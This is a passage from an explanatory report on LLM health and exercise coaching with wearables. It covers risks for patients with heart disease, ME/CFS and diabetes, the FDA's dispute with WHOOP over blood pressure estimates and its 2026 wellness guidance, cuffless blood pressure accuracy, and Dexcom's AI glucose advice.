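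In watch data, this deterioration can look like a loss of motivation. The person walks less, sleeps badly and has a higher resting pulse. A coach designed to increase activity might offer encouragement and suggest a short walk. It should first ask whether the person has gained weight suddenly over the past few days, has swollen ankles or gets breathless when lying flat.

*Cardia-AI* (Momin and Mansoor, 2025) describes a prototype that combines watch data with medical records. In the demonstration, a 54-year-old woman with heart failure and diabetes asks whether light activity is safe, because her pulse rises with the slightest effort. The model, BioMistral-7B, replies that a modest rise is normal when she starts to move, and suggests short walks under a clinician's supervision. It also lists the symptoms for which she should call for help.

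The advice is reasonable for a stable patient. The software also scans each question for warning signs such as chest pain, fainting or a sustained fast pulse, but it can't find symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned, and the published examples of warning signs don't include sudden weight gain. The woman was a persona built from an anonymous hospital record, watch readings from the researchers' own device and artificial blood pressure data. The demonstration therefore shows only that the parts of the system work together.

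The right exercise advice for people with irregular heart rhythms depends on the type of rhythm. The 2023 US guideline recommends regular moderate-to-vigorous exercise for most people with atrial fibrillation because it reduces symptoms. But in some inherited heart conditions, the adrenaline released during hard exercise can trigger a life-threatening rhythm. The European Society of Cardiology's 2020 guideline on exercise and heart disease therefore recommends assessing these patients individually before they take up intense sport.

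Heart-rate targets are also less useful for these patients. In atrial fibrillation, some beats are too weak to produce a clear pulse at the wrist, so a watch may show too low a heart rate and lead the coach to recommend more effort. Someone with an implanted defibrillator has to stay well below the heart rate at which the device delivers a shock. Watch data don't usually include this limit, but the clinic that programmed the device can supply it. A coach should screen every user for fainting during exercise, a family history of sudden death at a young age, and implanted heart devices, and should not prescribe hard exercise to anyone who reports any of these until a clinician has assessed them.

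### When the harm comes two days later

Myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), is a long-term illness in which even slight exertion can make symptoms much worse. This reaction, called post-exertional malaise, typically begins hours or days after the activity and can last for days, weeks or longer. Some people with long COVID also have this reaction.

The delay makes it hard for a coach to connect the harm with its cause. Suppose a user with undiagnosed ME/CFS manages three short walks in a week. Bloom's coach is designed to praise a completed plan and discuss a gentle increase if the person is still below the recommended activity level, which is sensible for a healthy beginner. If the longer walks put this user in bed two days later, the app records missed sessions, and the coach is likely to propose an easier plan and then start building up again.

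HealthGuru's algorithm would have a similar problem. It rates an activity by the sleep score that follows, so a crash two days later might not count against the activity that caused it. The bonus for unfamiliar activities would also lead it to recommend some with unknown effects on the user. One participant in the trial became more active after the chatbot attributed their sleepiness to inactivity. That explanation may well have been right for this participant, but in someone with ME/CFS, the illness causes the inactivity, and the same advice could make them much worse.

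In its 2021 guideline on ME/CFS, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to offer patients programmes with fixed increases in exercise, or any exercise programme as a cure. It recommends energy management, which means planning activity and rest to stay within one's limits. Patients who feel ready to do more can try a physical activity programme under a specialist physiotherapist.

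The World Health Organization suggests similar pacing for people with long COVID whose symptoms worsen after exertion. It also advises clinicians to rule out heart problems and drops in blood oxygen during exertion before considering exercise training. Patients without these problems may benefit from a gradual increase in exercise, so a coach can't safely give everyone with long COVID the same advice.

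A useful screening question is, "After activity that you used to manage easily, do you feel much worse later that day or over the next few days?" The coach should ask it before giving the first plan and again after any infection, because the answer may have changed. A watch can still help people who answer yes. NICE suggests using activity trackers and heart-rate monitors that patients already own to make tracking their activity easier. For these users, the coach would have to treat a rising step count, which most fitness apps reward, as a possible warning.

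### The case for coaching people who have no coach

Inactivity is a risk to consider alongside unsafe coaching. Regular activity lowers the risk of heart disease, diabetes, depression and early death, but Jörke and colleagues cite estimates that one in four adults worldwide, and nearly half of those in the United States, get less than the recommended amount of exercise. For many users, a fair comparison is therefore between an imperfect coach and no coach.

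Human coaches are scarce even where good programmes exist. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *AI for Diabetes Prevention* (2026), nearly 100 million US adults have prediabetes, and about 70% of them will develop type 2 diabetes during their lives. The human-led Diabetes Prevention Program reduced new cases by 58%, but its national version does not reach 99% of those eligible. Cost is also a barrier, with one personal training session costing about $37 in the gyms the Chongqing researchers surveyed.

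Excessive caution can also do harm. If a chatbot tells everyone with high blood pressure to get medical clearance before going for a walk, some will wait months for an appointment and others will give up.

Scarcity is a strong argument for automated coaching in general, but a weaker one for LLM coaching in particular. The Johns Hopkins app matched human coaches without an LLM, as far as the published descriptions show, and Bloom's users became about as active without an LLM as with one. An LLM would have to offer a further benefit to justify its added risks. The best candidate is flexibility, which matters most to people whose pain, disability or treatment makes a standard programme unsuitable. These people are also the most likely to be harmed if the coach misses a fact about their health.

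A coaching system could keep much of this flexibility without letting the LLM decide how hard a patient should exercise. Before the first plan, a fixed questionnaire could ask about medicines, chest pain, fainting and symptoms that worsen some time after exercise. For people who report a hazard, a clinician could set limits, and ordinary software could block any plan that exceeds them. The LLM would still help with scheduling, motivation and choosing between a walk and a bike ride. One appointment to set limits, with a review when treatment changes, would take far less professional time than weekly coaching.

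A trial of exercise coaching by a large language model (LLM) would have to recruit people who take insulin, have heart failure or have another condition that changes the effect of exercise. The researchers would need to randomly assign half of them to use the LLM, follow everyone for months, and count low-glucose episodes, fainting, hospital admissions and lasting relapses as carefully as they count steps.

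## WHOOP's blood pressure feature and the US rules for wellness products

In the United States, a company can sell an exercise coach without running such a trial if the coach counts as a general wellness product. Until 2026 it was unclear whether a wearable that estimates blood pressure could count as one. The FDA and WHOOP, which makes a screenless fitness band, argued about this from May 2025 to June 2026, and the FDA changed its policy before the dispute ended. The revised policy also affects what an LLM can write about sensor readings without its maker needing the FDA's permission.

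### The dispute

WHOOP launched Blood Pressure Insights in May 2025 for members on its highest subscription tier. The user first takes a reading with an inflatable cuff. The band then records the pulse optically during sleep, and a model estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart rate variability and the shape of the pulse wave. The app gave a systolic figure (the pressure when the heart beats) and a diastolic figure (the pressure between beats), on a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange. WHOOP says it trained the model on over 32,000 sleep sessions from more than 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings.

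FDA officials met the company twice that May and told it that the feature was a medical device. WHOOP disagreed and kept selling it. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product that provides one is intended for diagnosis even if its maker denies it. The agency had already cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels never mentioned hypertension. It also objected to the coloured gauge, which marked a target range, and quoted the company's website, which promised "medical-grade" insights. The FDA found WHOOP's disclaimers insufficient, partly because some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

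The FDA added that the feature would be too risky for the wellness policy even if its purpose were wellness. Someone with hypertension who gets falsely low readings at home may stop worrying. If a clinic then measures high blood pressure, the doctor may attribute it to nerves about the visit (white-coat hypertension) because the home readings look normal. The person may then go untreated until they have a stroke or heart attack.

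WHOOP compared the feature to breathing rate and heart rate variability, which wearables commonly show without clearance. The company's *We Stand by Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* also relied on its in-app disclaimers and a 2016 law that excludes healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a device. WHOOP said the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. The warning letter cites no measured error, but the FDA had not reviewed the accuracy either. Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that the company would not disable the feature.

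On 16 September the FDA widened its warning to every brand. Its *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) told consumers to avoid unauthorised blood pressure features on watches and rings, and listed inappropriate medication changes among the risks. It said such products fell outside the wellness policy because they were neither solely for wellness nor low risk.

Three lawyers, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), called the FDA's approach aggressive in *Blood Pressure Rising*. They noted that Robert F. Kennedy, the health secretary, had told Congress a few weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow (2026) argued that by the FDA's logic a bathroom scale would be a medical device, because weight is inherently associated with diagnosing obesity. But she also found WHOOP's defence weak, because a feature that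 needs a medical device for calibration probably functions as one itself, and because the company sold it in the same tier as its FDA-cleared heart features. Both criticisms seem right. The FDA's theory would have covered almost any body measurement, and WHOOP's marketing relied on the credibility of medical devices while the company denied making one.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA relaxed its wellness guidance to allow blood pressure estimates from optical sensors under certain conditions. STAT's *Blood pressure tech floods the market after FDA relaxes wearables oversight* quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, promising to "get out of the way" of products that made no medical claims. In March, Samsung released a feature that shows systolic and diastolic readings, and in May, Oura announced two blood pressure features for its ring.

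The FDA closed the WHOOP case on 17 June. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), the agency said it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified", but that this did not cover later changes or other products. The FDA did not rule that the feature is not a device, and it did not endorse the feature's accuracy. A company spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the modifications were "purely visual" (*FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*). If so, the blood pressure estimates are no more accurate than they were when the FDA warned that errors in them could lead to strokes.

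### How well a band can estimate blood pressure

A cuff squeezes an artery and finds the pressures at which the blood flow changes, whereas an optical sensor detects only changes in blood volume under the skin. Higher pressure stiffens the artery wall, so the pulse wave travels faster and changes shape. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* explains that an optical device measures this timing or shape and converts it to pressure using a calibration specific to one person at one moment. Posture, movement and the height of the wrist relative to the heart can all distort the result.

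Calibration also makes these devices easy to overrate. Suppose the cuff reads 118 for one user and 142 for another, and a device repeats those numbers every morning. As long as both people stay close to their starting values, its average error will be small, and it will correctly show who has higher pressure. If the second person's pressure climbs to 160, the device will still report 142. A fair test therefore has to continue long after calibration and include real changes in pressure, such as those caused by a new medicine.

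Most validation of cuffless blood pressure devices takes place immediately after calibration, with people keeping still, according to an American Heart Association statement summarised by Cohen and Brady (2025) in *Top Things to Know*. There is no ISO standard yet for cuffless devices that give occasional readings. The review *Non-invasive blood pressure monitoring using wearables for cardiovascular risk assessment* reports that optical methods are often less reliable for systolic than for diastolic pressure.

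*Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)* (Bustamante-Rodríguez, Ballena-Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 sources, including 33 studies of cuffless wearables and portable devices. Some devices agreed well with a cuff under specific conditions, while others failed in daily life or could not track changes in blood pressure. In an independent evaluation, a device from the company Aktiia had trouble detecting the normal overnight fall in blood pressure and the effects of medication. A cheap smartwatch, the KC08, was unsuitable for everyday clinical use. In a large Microsoft project, errors depended on whether the person's posture matched the one used for calibration. Because the results vary so much, a favorable study of one brand is little evidence that another brand's device is accurate.

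*Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management* compared a cuffless wrist monitor with a home cuff in 25 people with an average age of 59. Across 72 periods of overlapping use, the cuffless monitor's average systolic pressure was 4.9 mmHg higher than the cuff's, with a standard deviation of 11.3. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of the cuffless averages lie between 17 mmHg below and 27 mmHg above the cuff's. A person whose cuff average is 128 might therefore see a cuffless average anywhere from 111 to 155. These are averages over many readings, so wearing the device for longer may not fix the problem. However, some of the difference may reflect real changes in blood pressure, because the two devices' readings were not simultaneous.

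That study tested a different device, so it doesn't measure WHOOP's error. WHOOP's *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery* describes internal testing and states that the feature "has not been independently validated". The 2025 US blood pressure guideline advises against using cuffless devices for clinical decisions until they become more precise, according to the American Heart Association's *CHTI Newsletter 1225* (2026).

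### The legal test, step by step

*General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document, explains the FDA's policy. Such guidance sets out how the agency interprets the law and plans to enforce it, but does not bind companies or the agency.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a software function is not a device if its maker intends it for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease. An app that records workouts so that users can maintain good cardiovascular health qualifies for this exclusion because its stated purpose refers to an organ but no illness. The exclusion applies only to software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that physical products with the same purpose rely on enforcement discretion instead.

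The FDA's second category of wellness use covers products that link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease. The maker may claim that healthy choices "may help to reduce the risk of" a disease or "may help living well with" it, if the link is generally accepted in medicine. The FDA's examples include an app that tracks calories and helps users keep a healthy weight, which may help them live well with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. Because these claims relate to disease, the products depend on the FDA's enforcement discretion even if they are software. A company could apparently market an LLM exercise coach to people with type 2 diabetes in this way, and the FDA would not check whether the coach asks about insulin.

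A wellness product must also be low risk. A product doesn't qualify if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses an intervention or technology that could endanger people without regulatory controls, such as a laser. The FDA also recommends considering whether it already regulates products of the same type. In 2025, it cited its regulation of similar products as one reason for treating WHOOP's estimates as too risky. Most of the FDA's examples of risky products involve physical dangers such as burns, infection and electrical stimulation. In its workout-app example, the FDA acknowledges that inaccuracy is a risk but still counts the app as low risk because its maker makes no disease claims. The test is poorly suited to LLMs because their advice can be dangerous without any physical contact, for example if someone with heart failure is advised to run.

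Under conditions new in 2026, a non-invasive wearable may estimate blood pressure, glucose or blood oxygen if its maker intends the figures solely for wellness and does not offer the product as a substitute for an authorised device. Its outputs must not guide specific clinical action. The app may show values and trends and relate them to sleep or stress, but the product's advertising, interface and functions may not include diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance or claims to be "medical grade". The maker must have validated any values that look like those clinicians use.

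The last condition is weaker than it sounds. At a public briefing in February 2026, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said the policy sets no specific requirements for validation. The maker can do the testing itself, and the FDA encourages publication but doesn't require it. A maker could probably satisfy the condition with an unpublished test done just after calibration, and the useless device described above might also pass such a test.

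The FDA's examples show how the rules combine.

| Product | FDA's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Wristband that shows sleep, pulse and optical blood pressure estimates to assess activity and recovery | Wellness product, if the blood pressure values are validated |
| Optical wearable that estimates lactate, haemoglobin and electrolyte balance for elite athletes | Wellness product, if the values are validated |
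| Microneedle glucose sensor that shows the effects of food, labelled as unsuitable for people with diabetes or prediabetes | Not low risk, because it pierces the skin |
| Software that gives wellness advice based on glucose readings from a separate medical device | May be a wellness product |

The microneedle sensor fails even though the FDA accepts its nutrition claim. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that a wearable could estimate glucose for nutrition if its label excludes people with diabetes and prediabetes, but the sensor would have to work without piercing the skin. In the FDA's *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose*, the agency warned that it had not authorised any watch or ring to do this on its own. The more practical option is software that reads an authorised sensor. The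 sensor remains a regulated device, while the advice based on it may need no review. (The FDA's TEMPO pilot offers some devices for chronic disease a separate route under enforcement discretion.)

A label that excludes people with diabetes is also a weak safeguard, because many people with prediabetes don't know they have it. An LLM that gives food advice could at least ask about diagnoses and medicines, but the guidance does not require this.

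### Three sentences from the same readings

Suppose a 58-year-old man takes medicine for high blood pressure and has told his health agent so. His band shows that he slept five and a half hours and that his resting pulse is up four beats per minute. His estimated systolic pressure averaged 146 this week, up from his usual 134. An LLM could write any of these sentences.

| Sentence | Likely status under the FDA's policy |
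|---|---|
| "You slept less than usual, and your resting pulse was slightly higher." | Wellness: it compares him with his own baseline and mentions no disease |
| "Your blood pressure was higher than usual this week, so you may want to check with your doctor." | Wellness, if the estimates are validated: it suggests an evaluation without naming a disease or treatment |
| "Your blood pressure is still too high on this medicine, so ask about raising your dose." | Medical device: it judges a treatment and suggests changing it |

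A wellness product may notify users that seeing a professional could help, as long as the message doesn't name a disease, give a clinical threshold, recommend a treatment or call the reading abnormal. The notices also can't amount to ongoing monitoring of a disease. Deoras's sample message told a user with a high resting heart rate to "check with your doctor if this is an unexpected result". He said such notices also shouldn't use colours or sounds that mark a reading as abnormal, which partly answers Karow's complaint in January that the guidance didn't address colour coding.

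The blood pressure sentence would therefore lose its protection if the LLM added that 146 is above the threshold for hypertension. An LLM may well add this, because it makes the answer more informative. The rules on naming diseases are also hard to apply to a health agent. Deoras said that products in the lifestyle-and-disease category do not perform non-invasive sensing. However, the slides for the same briefing, *Refresh on General Wellness* (Roberts and Deoras, 2026), exempt products that meet that category's terms from the ban on disease references. A text-only coach can mention type 2 diabetes in the approved way, but it is unclear whether an agent that also interprets sensor readings can.

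The dose sentence is treatment guidance, so it is a device function even though it leaves the decision to a doctor. It is also the most dangerous of the three. The 12-point rise could be noise if the band's errors are as large as those of the COOL-BP monitor, or the man may have slept badly or missed some tablets. A higher dose could then make his blood pressure too low and cause a fall. A careful doctor would take cuff readings first, but the LLM has already suggested a higher dose.

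The wording that best fits the policy is not always the best medical advice. The man should measure his blood pressure with a cuff for several days before he calls anyone. The guidance doesn't settle whether telling him this counts as recommending a specific clinical action. The guidance also contains no exception for emergencies. If he mentions chest pain, the agent should tell him to call an ambulance, regardless of how this affects its legal status.

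### Fixed claims, changing answers

The maker of an ordinary fitness watch can write a few dozen messages and have a lawyer check each one, but an LLM writes a new reply every time, on a subject the user chooses. The man in the example might ask whether his medicine is working. A product sold for sleep and recovery then has to refuse, change the subject or give a medical answer.

Intended use also depends on a product's claims and design, so one stray sentence would not necessarily turn a wellness app into a device. But the FDA's 2026 conditions also cover a product's functions and outputs. An app that regularly gives dose advice has that function, even if its advertising mentions only sleep. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), another law firm's analysis, states that companies can add insights from generative AI if their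 marketing and labelling stay within general wellness. Companies must meet that condition, but the AI's replies must also stay within general wellness.

The guidance doesn't specify how many medical replies would make a chatbot a device, and testing can't rule out such replies entirely. If a maker tests 3,000 conversations and finds no dose advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At 500,000 replies a day, that would be 500 with dose advice. The same request can also get different answers, as Geoffrey Fowler found with his heart grades.

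A filter that blocks words such as "hypertension" would make the product legally safer but might make it medically worse, because the agent could not discuss an illness the user had just mentioned. A better design would use fixed, reviewed messages for blood pressure and let the LLM write freely only about sleep and exercise habits. The company's records also matter, because a chatbot company may have logs that let it count the users who monitor hypertension with its product. Karow criticised the FDA for citing such users of WHOOP's feature without saying how many there were.

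The Congressional Research Service found in February 2026 that the guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products. It said that developers and consumers don't always know when the wellness policy covers AI analysis of wearable data, and that questions also remain about generative AI. The FDA discusses possible rules for generative AI in a separate 2026 paper.

### Why the exemption for doctors' software does not cover patients

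On the same day as the wellness guidance, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients. (It replaced this text with another version on 29 January, according to Chen (2026), in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software*.) The 2016 law excludes some of this software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

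- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical measuring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The main change in 2026 concerns software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional instead of several options. The FDA had been stricter about such software but will now ease enforcement for some of it, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, because most of the earlier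 policy remains.

None of this exempts advice to patients. The FDA limits the guidance to software for "health care professionals," the statute's own term. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* notes that the agency kept its separate policies on software for patients and caregivers. The user's profession matters because the law relies on professionals to catch the software's mistakes, as shown by the condition on independent review quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*.

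Suppose software shows a physician a week of cuff readings, recent kidney tests and the relevant guideline, and suggests a higher dose. It could qualify for the exemption, because the physician can check each item and reject the suggestion. An app that gives the patient the same advice with the same references can't qualify. The patient can read the sources but usually can't tell whether they apply to him. Citations may even make him too trusting, since laypeople in Google's tests rated the agent that cited sources much more trustworthy.

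The CITI Program, which provides compliance training, warns that software is more likely to count as a medical device if it analyses signals or patterns. A health agent that interprets continuous sensor data might therefore count as one even if only doctors used it. The program also says that decision support software for patients is generally a device, so a company that advises patients directly has to stay within the wellness policy, find another exemption or seek FDA authorisation.

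### Is the looser policy a good idea?

Supporters of the new policy value its clarity. Makary said it would make regulators' decisions less subjective and reduce guesswork for developers. Quashie, an industry representative, said in Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market* that wearables companies had long been confused about the line between medical and wellness products. He predicted many new tools within two years.

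The feature might also benefit people's health, because high blood pressure often has no symptoms and a rough wrist estimate might lead someone to use a cuff for the first time in years. Karow asks what harm there is in a person with hypertension checking an estimate, when a warning sign would probably lead to a proper test.

Her argument works only for people who see a high number. People who have high blood pressure but see a normal number have no reason to take the next step. Apple's hypertension notification also misses most people with high blood pressure, but at least it doesn't give them false evidence that they are well, as a band does when it shows them 122/78 every morning. Whether estimates do more good than harm depends on how many people use a cuff because of a high estimate and how many don't because of a normal one, which none of the accuracy studies measured.

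The policy will also make it harder for the FDA to learn about the risks of products it has already classed as low risk. The agency does not intend to check whether makers of wellness products follow its rules on registration, manufacturing quality or reports of injuries and malfunctions. If a falsely normal blood pressure estimate contributes to a stroke, the maker may never report it.

Companies also have less reason to seek clearance. In 2025, Apple obtained it for a hypertension notification and Aktiia for a blood pressure monitor. A competitor can now show daily systolic and diastolic figures without review if it avoids medical claims. The FDA still reviews some of these products as medical devices, and *FDA tackles BP wearables in new draft guidance* (McCarty, 2026) reports that the agency proposed guidance for cuffless monitors later in January. But a user who sees 128/82 on two devices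 may not know that the FDA has reviewed only one of them.

On balance, the policy is defensible for showing trends to healthy people, provided that the maker has tested the estimates well. It is much harder to defend when an LLM explains the same numbers to someone who takes blood pressure medicine. The FDA could reduce the risk without reviewing every product before sale by requiring makers to report serious injuries and to publish how large their products' errors are several weeks after calibration. These requirements would probably need more than a guidance document, which can only recommend.

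### What the Federal Trade Commission can still do

Products that the FDA leaves alone are still subject to consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it expects companies to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for their health claims. In 2016 it settled with Aura Labs, which had claimed that its phone app, Instant Blood Pressure, was as accurate as a cuff. The FTC alleged that this claim was false. The FTC could bring a similar case against a company that exaggerates the accuracy of a wellness band or an AI coach.

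The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to many health apps that the US medical privacy law doesn't cover. Companies must tell users and the FTC when someone obtains identifiable health data without the user's permission, including when the company itself shared the data. The rule matters for health agents because a conversation about blood pressure can reveal diagnoses and medicines that the sensor record doesn't contain.

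The FTC does not test products before sale, so it usually acts only after customers have bought them. Its rules on deception have little effect on a company that makes modest claims. WHOOP openly states that nobody has independently validated its feature, which would make a deception case harder, but users still see a blood pressure reading. The FTC might instead argue that a practice is unfair, which requires showing that it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A falsely normal reading could qualify, because the user cannot detect the error without a cuff. The FTC would still have to prove the injury, and makers of wellness products don't have to send the FDA the reports that would help the FTC do so.

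## Dexcom's glucose sensors: AI advice for prediabetes and diabetes

A glucose sensor that pierces the skin can't be a wellness product, but software that gives food and exercise tips based on its readings may be one. Dexcom, a US company that makes continuous glucose monitors (CGMs), has products of both kinds. In 2024 it added AI-written advice to an over-the-counter sensor without submitting the advice to the FDA for review. In 2026 it proposed a program that would also help detect diabetes, which is a medical purpose. The FDA agreed to let Medicare patients use the program before evaluating whether it works.

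### From weekly tips to screening

In March 2024, the FDA cleared Dexcom's Stelo, the first continuous glucose monitor sold over the counter in the United States, for adults who don't use insulin, whether or not they have diabetes. Its app updates readings every 15 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA clears 1st OTC glucose monitor*. Stelo has no alarm for dangerously low glucose, so it isn't suitable for people prone to low glucose. In June 2026, the FDA extended the clearance to children aged two and older, according to epocrates' *FDA clears first OTC continuous glucose monitor for children* (2026).

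Dexcom (2024) announced in December that Google's Gemini models would personalise Stelo's Weekly Insights using the wearer's glucose, activity and sleep data. The announcement does not specify a version of Gemini, so outside researchers can't tell from it which model to test. A Dexcom spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the company had evaluated the feature under FDA guidance and concluded that it needed no premarket submission.

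That conclusion was plausible for tips about meals and sleep, and an example in the FDA's 2026 wellness guidance supports it. But in August 2024, Dexcom had marketed its Stelo sensor as designed to help people with type 2 diabetes or prediabetes reach their HbA1c goals (Dexcom, 2024). Someone who bought it for that reason would probably treat the weekly tips as help with their diabetes, whatever the tips' legal category. Some of these buyers take sulfonylureas, tablets that can cause low glucose during or after exercise, so an ordinary suggestion to walk more could be risky for them.

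HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red blood cells, that has glucose attached to it. It reflects average glucose over three months, so one large meal hardly changes it. In the United States, an HbA1c of 5.7% to 6.4% indicates prediabetes, and 6.5% or more indicates diabetes.

Dexcom's newer product, the Glucose Health Program, combines readings from Stelo or the prescription G7 sensor with information on food, activity, sleep and stress (Dexcom, 2026). Dexcom intends it as an aid in screening for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and says it may help lower HbA1c in people with prediabetes. The screening claim alone excludes the program from the wellness category, according to an FDA statement quoted in RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*.

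| | Stelo's AI advice | Glucose Health Program |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Personal tips on diet, exercise and sleep | Aid in screening for diabetes; may lower HbA1c in prediabetes |
| Users | Stelo customers, who should not be taking insulin | Patients in a Medicare payment model, with their clinicians or caregivers |
| Reason for no premarket review | Dexcom's own reading of FDA guidance | The FDA's enforcement discretion for this program |
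| Evidence the maker owes the FDA about the advice | None before sale, on Dexcom's reading | Performance data during use, then an application for authorisation |

It is not entirely clear that an LLM writes the program's guidance. The FDA and Dexcom refer only to "AI insights" and an "AI-powered" program. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the insights as generative AI. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* names two other companies in the pilot as using generative AI, but not Dexcom. Whether the program uses an LLM matters for testing because nobody can check all of an LLM's messages in advance.

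The program's users could also include people at higher risk than Stelo's users. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) places the program in two groups of conditions, one of which includes diabetes, and lists its contraindications as "N/A". The entry does not exclude people who take insulin. They can use the G7, and a tip about skipping a snack before exercise could be dangerous for them.

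### How the sensor works and how far off it can be

A CGM has a thin filament that sits in the fluid between the cells just under the skin. An enzyme on the filament reacts with glucose and produces a small electric current, which the sensor's software converts into a glucose value. Glucose takes several minutes to pass from the blood into this fluid. If blood glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute and the sensor is ten minutes behind, it will read about 20 mg/dL too low even if it measures the fluid perfectly.

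Manufacturers usually summarise the error as the mean absolute relative difference (MARD). Researchers take the difference between each sensor reading and its paired blood test result, ignore its sign, and divide it by the blood result to get a percentage. MARD is the average of these percentages. The following example uses four invented pairs.

| Blood glucose (mg/dL) | Sensor (mg/dL) | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
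|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68 | 12 | 15% |
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 10% |
| 150 | 147 | 3 | 2% |
| 200 | 186 | 14 | 7% |

The MARD is (15 + 10 + 2 + 7) ÷ 4 = 8.5%. In slides for the California State Assembly, Dexcom describes itself as the first company to achieve a single-digit MARD. This imaginary sensor's MARD is also in single digits, yet it read 68 when the person's glucose was 80. Doctors usually treat anything below 70 as low, so the sensor wrongly indicated low glucose. MARD also doesn't show whether readings are too high or too low, so two sensors with the same MARD could differ in whether they miss low glucose or falsely report it.

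The FDA's standard for integrated CGMs, the class that includes Stelo, also covers errors in individual readings. For glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, a maker has to show that more than 70% of readings fall within 15% of the blood result. A sensor could pass with more than a quarter of its readings in this range off by more than 15%. That may be acceptable for following a trend over a day, but it makes a single reading weak evidence for changing a diet.

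Lying on the arm with the sensor can also cause a sharp, false drop in the reading, because the pressure reduces the fluid that reaches the filament. Suppose the app records 55 mg/dL for 25 minutes at 3 a.m. A language model could tell a healthy person to eat before bed because of a low that never happened. But if it always dismissed such readings, it could miss a dangerous low in someone who takes insulin or a sulfonylurea. The right advice depends on what medicines the person takes and whether they slept on that arm, neither of which is in the glucose record. A finger-prick test during a later episode would help show whether the lows are real.

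### What a spike means without diabetes

Everyone's glucose rises after meals. In *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Profiles in Healthy Nondiabetic Participants* (2019), Shah, DuBose and colleagues used a Dexcom sensor to record glucose in 153 healthy people aged 7 to 80. The typical participant spent about 30 minutes a day above 140 mg/dL and 15 minutes below 70 mg/dL. A brief reading of 150 mg/dL after lunch is therefore no sign of diabetes, and a short overnight low does not necessarily indicate a problem.

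Apps often encourage users to flatten these spikes. A person who sees 145 after porridge and 115 after bacon and eggs could conclude that the bacon is healthier, but the glucose reading does not measure saturated fat, fibre or salt. The difference may not recur, because sleep, earlier meals and exercise also change the response. There is little evidence that reducing normal spikes prevents disease in healthy people, and some users could avoid fruit and whole grains for no benefit.

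Normal-looking sensor readings can also mislead. Doctors diagnose diabetes from HbA1c or from blood glucose measured under set conditions, such as after an overnight fast. They have no agreed way to diagnose it from ten days of sensor readings, so someone whose readings look normal may still need a blood test. An LLM that congratulates them on healthy glucose could discourage them from getting one.

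Converting sensor data into an estimated HbA1c doesn't solve the problem. The healthy adults in Shah and colleagues' study typically had an average glucose of about 99 mg/dL. The formula on most CGM reports, called the glucose management indicator, is 3.31 + 0.02392 × average glucose, which gives 5.7%, the threshold for prediabetes. An older formula, (average glucose + 46.7) ÷ 28.7, gives 5.1%, well within the normal range. The first formula was based on data from people with diabetes and evidently does not suit healthy people. Even with a better formula, sensor error would remain a problem. By the older formula, the prediabetes range of 5.7% to 6.5% spans only about 23 mg/dL of average glucose, so a sensor that consistently read 8 mg/dL too high would shift the estimate by about a third of that range.

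Innolitics' *How TEMPO and ACCESS Could Support Wearable Diagnostic AI* (2026) favours the pilot that admitted Dexcom, but reports that the American Diabetes Association finds insufficient evidence for using continuous glucose monitors to screen for or diagnose prediabetes or diabetes. A useful study would need to compare the software's results with proper diagnoses in people like its future users, and show when a record has too many gaps for the software to give a result.

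Dexcom would also have to show that its screening adds something to an HbA1c test, which needs only one blood sample. The strongest case for the screening is in people who already wear a sensor but have put off the blood test. Prompting them to get tested could lead to an earlier diagnosis, but the screening could delay diagnosis if people treat its result as a replacement for the test.

### What language models do with glucose data

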